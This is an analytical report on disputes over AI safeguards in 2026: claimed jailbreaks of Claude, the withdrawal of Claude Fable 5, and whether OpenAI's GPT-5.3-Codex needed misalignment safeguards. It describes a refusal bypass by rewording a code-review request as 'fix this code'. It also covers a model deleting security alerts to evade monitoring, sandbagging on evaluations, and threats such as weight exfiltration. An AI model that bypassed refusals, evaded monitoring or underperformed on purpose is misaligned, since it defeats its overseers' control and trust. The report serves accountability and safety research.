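- **Duration:** It did not say whether it had reported the flaw to Anthropic or whether the method still worked.

AIM published neither the outputs nor any test data. Withholding the outputs is responsible if they were as dangerous as it said, but AIM could have published a success rate or an expert's opinion without revealing them. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the result publicly, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied. The only person quoted is AIM's chief technology officer, and the company sells AI security. It had recently made a similar announcement about Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which it said it had jailbroken in under five minutes.

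AIM may have got past the model's trained refusals without getting anything the classifier guards were built to stop. The announcement refers to refusal and containment mechanisms but does not mention classifiers. Anthropic says many universal jailbreaks are widely known for the refusal training of most AI models. A model can also write at length about smallpox in an alarming tone without providing the details the guards are meant to detect.

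The half-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the number of people already trying to break the guards for Anthropic's bounty. A team that could break the biology guards that quickly could have claimed the money, though it would have had to give up the publicity because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. AIM's claim could still be true, but it is too thinly documented to be strong evidence against Anthropic's determination.

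### Weaknesses in every system

UK AISI, which does not sell models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its report draws on two years of work and covers models released up to October 2025. The institute does not name the systems in its comparisons of safeguards, so its results cannot be used to challenge a particular developer's determination that its safeguards were sufficient. They do refute any suggestion that expert attackers could not jailbreak a frontier model of that period.

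UK AISI also reported that its jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. In February 2026, however, Anthropic wrote that most of the jailbreaks it knew of seemed to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially, based on what it called limited testing. Both accounts may be right, because a professional tester has reason to keep improving an attack, while a bounty hunter may submit the first version that satisfies the grader. A serious attacker would probably behave more like the professional. As the previous section described, Anthropic's own researchers later advised against relying on this loss of capability.

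UK AISI's best-known figure comes from two tests of biological safeguards, on models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. UK AISI credits this progress to added layers of protection and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. It expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

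However, the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied a published jailbreak in the 10-minute test but had to invent one in the 7-hour test. If that new jailbreak became public, the next person might also need only minutes to use it until the developer blocked it. The 40-fold increase therefore shows how much harder it had become to invent a jailbreak, and developers still have to keep jailbreaks from spreading. UK AISI adds that its measure counts how often a model complies with requests, not whether a novice could understand and use the answers.

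The progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, even on a well-protected model. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition to attack AI agents, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. UK AISI thinks robustness mostly depends on how much work a developer puts into its defences, which is a reason to test each developer's claim separately.

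More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper, a red-teamer, and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the cost of attacking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

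### The jailbreaks Anthropic knew about

Anthropic knows more than anyone else about which jailbreaks work on Claude. By February 2026, it had seen no publicly known universal jailbreak of its ASL-3 safeguards, but it had learned of some privately and fixed all but the latest. Anthropic did not say how many there were, and it withheld some details of its testing for public safety reasons.

This is encouraging, but the count of public jailbreaks depends on whether people publish their methods as well as on how robust the safeguards are. A method that a company announces but doesn't publish would not count as publicly known, so AIM's claim could be true without contradicting Anthropic's statement. FAR.AI's jailbreak of the biology guards would not count either. Excluding such jailbreaks is somewhat sensible, because a jailbreak that few people know is less dangerous, but it means the count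 could stay at zero while testers kept finding new jailbreaks.

Anthropic's priorities may help explain why its repairs were slow. It decides how to respond to a jailbreak based partly on whether the jailbreak is public and how well it works, and partly on the resources a repair would take and the inconvenience to legitimate users. Private jailbreaks may therefore take longer to fix. Ordinary software flaws can be quicker. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a way to take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Unlike most patches for a single software bug, a stricter classifier may make the product refuse legitimate questions.

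Researchers can estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by comparing what separate teams find. If two teams working independently each find ten jailbreaks and five are the same, a simple estimate puts the total at twenty (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If only one is the same, the estimate rises to a hundred. The method assumes all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, so it probably misses the hardest ones. Anthropic's remark about overlapping weaknesses suggests the company has some of the necessary information, but it published no counts.

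In a footnote, Anthropic added that if its output guards were down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, it would treat this as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. At that time, the guards had already been off for about nine months on its contractors' platforms. This was the longest known gap in its defences, and it did not result from a jailbreak.

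### Why outsiders can rarely prove their case

Unlike most critics, a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards may be unable to publish the best proof safely, because the model's answers could help someone build a weapon. Publishing the method is also dangerous until the developer has fixed the flaw. The researcher can show everything to the developer, but the developer then decides how serious the finding is and when to act on it.

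Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. He reports that these developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for repairs on their own and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without such contacts have fewer options. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

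According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both handle weapons-related findings through bounty programmes that researchers must be accepted into and that require an NDA. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Anthropic's bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it gives permission. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). This gives researchers more reason to report flaws but does not make the results easier for outsiders to see.

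There is a good argument for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm, and even a repaired jailbreak might help an attacker find a variant or break another company's model. But in conventional computer security, researchers usually kept a flaw private for a few months and then published it. A permanent ban on publication also protects the developer's reputation, because outsiders can't learn how many serious jailbreaks were reported or how slowly the developer repaired them.

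Developers also have an incentive to grade findings leniently, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the grading rubrics are often secret and differ between companies. The case of Claude Fable 5 showed that findings can have serious consequences. In June 2026, the US government acted over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted by Willison).

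After that dispute, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can take part without an NDA, publish their findings once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic also published a scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome both and want the same for biological and chemical weapons. They attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than a difference in risk. Even if details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to release, as Anthropic might argue, that would not explain why it needs to keep secret the number of jailbreaks and how long they take to fix.

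Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on different grounds, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tried the reporting tools built into Google's product and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a reply. They also suspect that some companies prefer not to receive reports, since a record of known flaws could be used against them in court, but they offer no direct evidence that this has led a company to ignore a report.

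Their main proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected developer and allow publication after a limited period. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Gleave's organisation could benefit from a larger role for outside testers, but these figures would let a reader judge whether a jailbreak still worked after its repair. Computer security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, though developers are free to ignore the reports.

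## Why did the US government have Claude Fable 5 withdrawn?

The US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026 because officials believed that its safeguards against hacking had failed and that Anthropic would not fix them or take the model down. Amazon researchers had got the model to reveal software flaws by rewording a request it had refused. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick. The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what the test exposed. But nobody has shown publicly whether the same trick would have worked on harder targets, where it could have been dangerous.

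### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and released the same model to the public as Fable 5. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), Fable 5 came with added safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. The government's objection concerned only the cyber safeguards.

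Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking abilities of models of this class made them too dangerous to release to the general public. It says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The case for releasing Fable therefore depended on its safeguards, mainly a set of classifier guards. Anthropic had deliberately tuned these to block many harmless requests as a safety margin.

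Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It had claimed that the safeguards reduced Fable's risks to roughly those of models already on the market, not that Fable was impossible to jailbreak.

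### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She has advised the government on cybersecurity and told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable to "review the code for security issues", and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

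Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same method, because a model has to find a flaw to fix it. The attacker could submit another organisation's code and compare the repaired version with the original to find the weakness. They would still need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited, which Moussouris's account does not mention. The two may be describing the same thing, since a common way to check a repair is to run an attack that used to work and see whether it now fails. But Anthropic had not mentioned any exploit code on 12 June, when it described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known flaws.

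Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These are Anthropic's own results, and an outsider would need Amazon's report to repeat the tests.

### From a phone call to an export control

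Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it also hosts Claude. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly shared its researchers' finding with Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

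At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they said is not public. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

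On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a national security threat, which it did not explain. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a developer, ran a script that messaged Fable about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

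Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter did not order a withdrawal, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

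Lutnick apparently wanted this result. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of a call that evening. According to the report, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the controls meant the model could not be out.

This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems. Even if he is right about the law, the safeguards could have been inadequate.

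### Had Anthropic refused to act?

The day after the shutdown, presidential adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cited a person familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic had at first insisted that the issue was not real and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

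In both accounts, Fable stayed online on Friday afternoon while Anthropic argued that the finding was not serious. Retraining a classifier and checking it against the reported technique takes longer than 90 minutes, so this does not show that Anthropic refused to repair the model. But Anthropic could have suspended Fable that afternoon and chose not to. Even thezvi, who thought the government's technical case was nonsense, believed Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued.

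Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible. This is true, since Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could be fully resistant, but it would be equally true of any other developer. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and nobody objected. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to models, but according to thezvi the scheme was not due to start until 31 July.

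The safeguards may not have been the only reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to its list of approved Mythos users, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

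These suspicions would help explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to take Mythos away from vetted users who were supposed to have fewer safeguards. To the extent that the other grievances influenced the decision, the withdrawal is weaker evidence of what officials thought of Fable's safeguards.

### Does any working bypass count?

According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases if the government applied the same rule to everyone. That seems right, because narrow jailbreaks are easier to find than universal ones, and UK AISI reported finding a universal one in every system whose safeguards it had tested, among models released up to October 2025.

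But the administration may have had a narrower rule. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in a model's safeguards matters when the model is exceptionally dangerous, and may not matter otherwise. The position is coherent, and some people would welcome its implication that the public should not have such models until someone invents much better safeguards. However, the government let Fable return less than three weeks later, though no one had invented such safeguards.

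Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by what they get a model to do. The least serious get it to do something that its classifiers block only as a precaution, others unlock one harmful ability, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic put the Amazon technique in the least serious group and called it a borderline case. Moussouris said it was not a bypass at all, because defenders need models to repair code.

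This is an overstatement. Fable refused one request and then gave much the same information in response to another. That is a bypass in the ordinary sense, even if the refusal was overcautious, and Anthropic itself later called the technique a bypass.

The exploit code also does not fit well in Anthropic's mildest category. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The list classes fixing simple or known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. It makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. By Anthropic's own description, the demonstration looks like a small failure of the classifiers, unless writing code to test a repair does not count as developing an exploit.

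### Dangerous compared with what?

Anthropic's other defence was that Fable had given the researchers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It built this comparison into the scale for grading cyber jailbreaks that it drafted after the dispute. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
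- how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

If the first score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Anyone could think of typing "Fix this code", so it would presumably score high on how easily attackers could obtain it. But if a dozen other models can do the same work, the first score would be zero and its availability wouldn't affect the rating.

Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

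Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense because withholding something attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But every release raises the baseline, which makes the test easier to pass. Several of the models Anthropic used to show that Fable added nothing were its own. If each developer measures itself against the rest, the total danger can keep rising without any one developer being at fault. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold avoided this problem by using a fixed baseline, the online resources available in 2023.

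The comparison also depends on the flaws the researchers used, which were either already public or planted by the researchers themselves. Because weaker models could find these flaws too, the test could not show how much more the strongest model could do. Anthropic was therefore justified in saying that the report exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the technique might still have exposed such ability on harder code.

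thezvi describes the best argument for the government's side with an image of a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The worrying part is that it got out. He did not accept the argument, but he proposed an experiment that could settle the matter. Testers would take real, unrepaired software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it with Fable and the "fix this code" technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable gave no advantage, the jailbreak would be as harmless as Anthropic said. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such a test.

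### The security profession's response

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed it, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what the report found.

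The letter also defended Fable by saying that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, a hole in Fable's safeguards hardly matters, but Anthropic also had less reason to restrict Mythos. The safeguards matter a great deal if Anthropic is right, and officials then had more reason to worry about the hole.

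A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, citing Politico. Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked. The disagreement was about how much it helped an attacker, and the official is not reported to have said whether the NSA assessed that. No named researcher outside the government appears to have argued publicly that the finding justified the controls. However, very few people had read the report of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic had picked the only outside expert known to have read it.

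### The terms of Fable's return

Mythos returned before Fable. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos without a licence to a list of approved organisations. He also wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the permission also covered foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown.

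In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She seems to have been wrong about this specific technique, although the 99% figure doesn't measure how well other wordings would work. She had also predicted that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders, and she was right, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

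When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so a user who repeated Amazon's test might get much the same help. The fix achieved almost nothing if the concern was the particular flaws in the report. It makes more sense if the concern was that the technique might give users access to the abilities Fable shares with Mythos, which is closer to the government's view than to Anthropic's.

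Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic is also working with other companies on a shared definition of a universal jailbreak.

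These commitments are officially voluntary. But when Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer that had just lost its best product for 18 days would probably hesitate to release the next one without asking the government. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

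### The unpublished evidence

The government never publicly explained how it had concluded that Fable was dangerous. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter of 12 June, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

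Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so if its researchers thought this of the old safeguards, the department's experts disagreed with the reason for the withdrawal. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view. CAISI's results, Amazon's report and the NSA's verification all appear to be unpublished.

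There is less reason to keep this report secret than one describing a jailbreak for biological weapons, because the technique has been public since mid-June and the flaws in Amazon's test were either already known or planted by the researchers. Publishing the report, with the exploit code removed if necessary, would help attackers very little and would let other researchers check Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

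## Did OpenAI release GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards?

On the plainest reading of its own policy, OpenAI lacked safeguards it had promised, although these concerned its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex more than the release to customers. The model writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026, four months before the dispute over Fable 5. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against the model deceiving the company or sabotaging its work. OpenAI replied that its policy required these safeguards only for models that can act alone over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no robust test for such autonomy.

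### The safeguards OpenAI did apply

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model at that level removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The company therefore could not rule it out and applied the High level as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this caveat when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported.

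For a model at this level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to guard the weights against theft, prevent misuse by outside users, help improve cyberdefence, and protect itself against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project's complaint was about the last requirement.

OpenAI had several safeguards against misuse. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, such as writing working malware. A fast classifier flags cybersecurity conversations for a second model, which judges how dangerous they are. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, high-risk traffic then goes to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI also records strikes against each account and requires people who often use the riskier functions to verify their identity.

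Tests found many gaps in these safeguards. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the answers. Red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, where "universal" meant that a jailbreak worked on all six sample requests in the test. UK AISI took about 10 hours to build a universal jailbreak that succeeded on roughly 78% of requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect people who got through. A critic could reasonably dispute that judgement, but the Midas Project raised a different issue.

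### Protection against the model itself

OpenAI's staff use its models for their own work, often before anyone else can. A model that is good at hacking and has access to the company's systems could, if so inclined, copy its own weights to an outside server or quietly sabotage safety research. It might also switch off the monitoring that would reveal this.

For High models, the framework requires OpenAI to show that it has dealt with every plausible route to such harm. An appendix lists five kinds of argument it can use, alone or together:

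- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It consistently acts on human values, even in new situations.
- It consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring systems catch harmful actions and stop them.
- The model lacks the access or permissions it would need.

OpenAI had some protection of the fourth kind. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for about five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it examined the model's actions afterward and could not block them. The framework's appendix lists asynchronous monitoring as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI acknowledged that its own version did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

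The Midas Project based most of its case on this admission. OpenAI had written that its main safeguard against a misbehaving model would not meet the framework's standard, so it needed either another argument or a reason why the standard did not apply.

### The disputed passage

The requirement appears in a table that lists each capability level, its risk and the safeguards it requires. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by a reference to the appendix and the words "for large-scale internal deployment". That column does not mention autonomy.

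The column on risk does mention long-range autonomy. Its first paragraph is about people using a model to multiply cyberattacks. The second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High capability alone was enough to require these safeguards. It said it had meant that a model needs them only if it is High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

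| | High cyber capability is enough | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it this way | The Midas Project and several other critics | OpenAI |
| Basis in the text | The safeguards column, which does not mention autonomy | The risk column, which does |
| Consequence for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI had to meet the misalignment standard before using the model widely in-house | OpenAI had no such duty unless the model had long-range autonomy |

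*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, who thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Having read the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), the Midas Project's own later account, reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

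The text supports the critics' reading. OpenAI states other conditions in the safeguards column, where it limits the misuse requirement to external deployment and the misalignment requirement to large-scale internal deployment. A condition about autonomy would belong there too. OpenAI's reading also makes the first argument in the appendix, that a model lacks long-range autonomy, impossible to use, because only models with that autonomy would need the safeguards in the first place.

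Still, a critic of OpenAI had pointed out the ambiguity ten months before the dispute, so the company did not invent it as an excuse. A footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, suggested that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and called the matter "not clear". The writer described OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety. Another part of the framework also gives OpenAI some support. It suggests requiring a misalignment report for a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That requirement would add nothing for cybersecurity if High alone already triggered the duty, though it would still matter for biology.

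The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Anthropic had done that in May 2025, when it rewrote its footnote on insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did not change its text and explained on release day what it had meant. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. A clarification may not need that review, but this one removed a duty that several careful readers thought the framework contained.

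In practice, the two readings are closer than the dispute suggests, because even if High capability triggers the duty, OpenAI could have met the standard by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. They differ mainly in who must prove what. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to produce evaluations showing that the model could not act autonomously and submit them in a Safeguards Report, while on OpenAI's reading it could proceed until there was evidence that the model could act autonomously.

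### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes tricking people if the plan requires it. A model could work unsupervised on ordinary code for a day without meeting this definition.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", citing proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A proxy evaluation measures something easier that should go along with the ability in question. OpenAI named only one in the system card, TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. OpenAI gave no score and did not say what score would have counted as long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that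 it had neither robust evaluations nor a settled threshold for the ability.

The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's own Cyber Range test, which gives a model an attacker's goal in a simulated network, also provided evidence of autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, though one success in 16 attempts was enough for a pass. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

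In the Cyber Range, the model once triggered too many security alerts to complete its task. It found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that collected the alerts, and deleted them. After OpenAI closed that route, the model kept trying similar things without success. This was not misbehaviour, because the model was playing an attacker in an exercise about evading defences. But the ability to get around monitoring is what would make a misaligned model dangerous inside OpenAI, which is the risk the framework describes.

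Other results favour OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints that the security company Irregular gave it. These scenarios are about the closest thing in the system card to a direct test. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped early, often because it asked for hints or gave up despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it, so it was not working very autonomously. OpenAI also cautioned that its Cyber Range has no defenders to detect and interrupt an attack, and contains fewer distractions than a real network.

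OpenAI may therefore have been right that the model did not meet the definition, but its reasoning was much less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. On autonomy, it relied on not yet having evidence of the ability, while admitting that it lacked a good way to check for it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the framework.

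Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found little covert deception overall, and its report does not show that the model held back on any test of autonomy. But a poor score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model sometimes underperforms on purpose. Apollo also noted that the model's greater skill at sabotage may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do.

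In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had shown "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI noticed the behavior because it had limited and monitored the model's use, and it paused access while it wrote new tests. The episode makes a clean result on tests designed for shorter tasks less reassuring, but it involved a later model, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was more autonomous than OpenAI thought.

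### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked mainly its reputation. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, changed this for the largest companies. Its main duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a briefing by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

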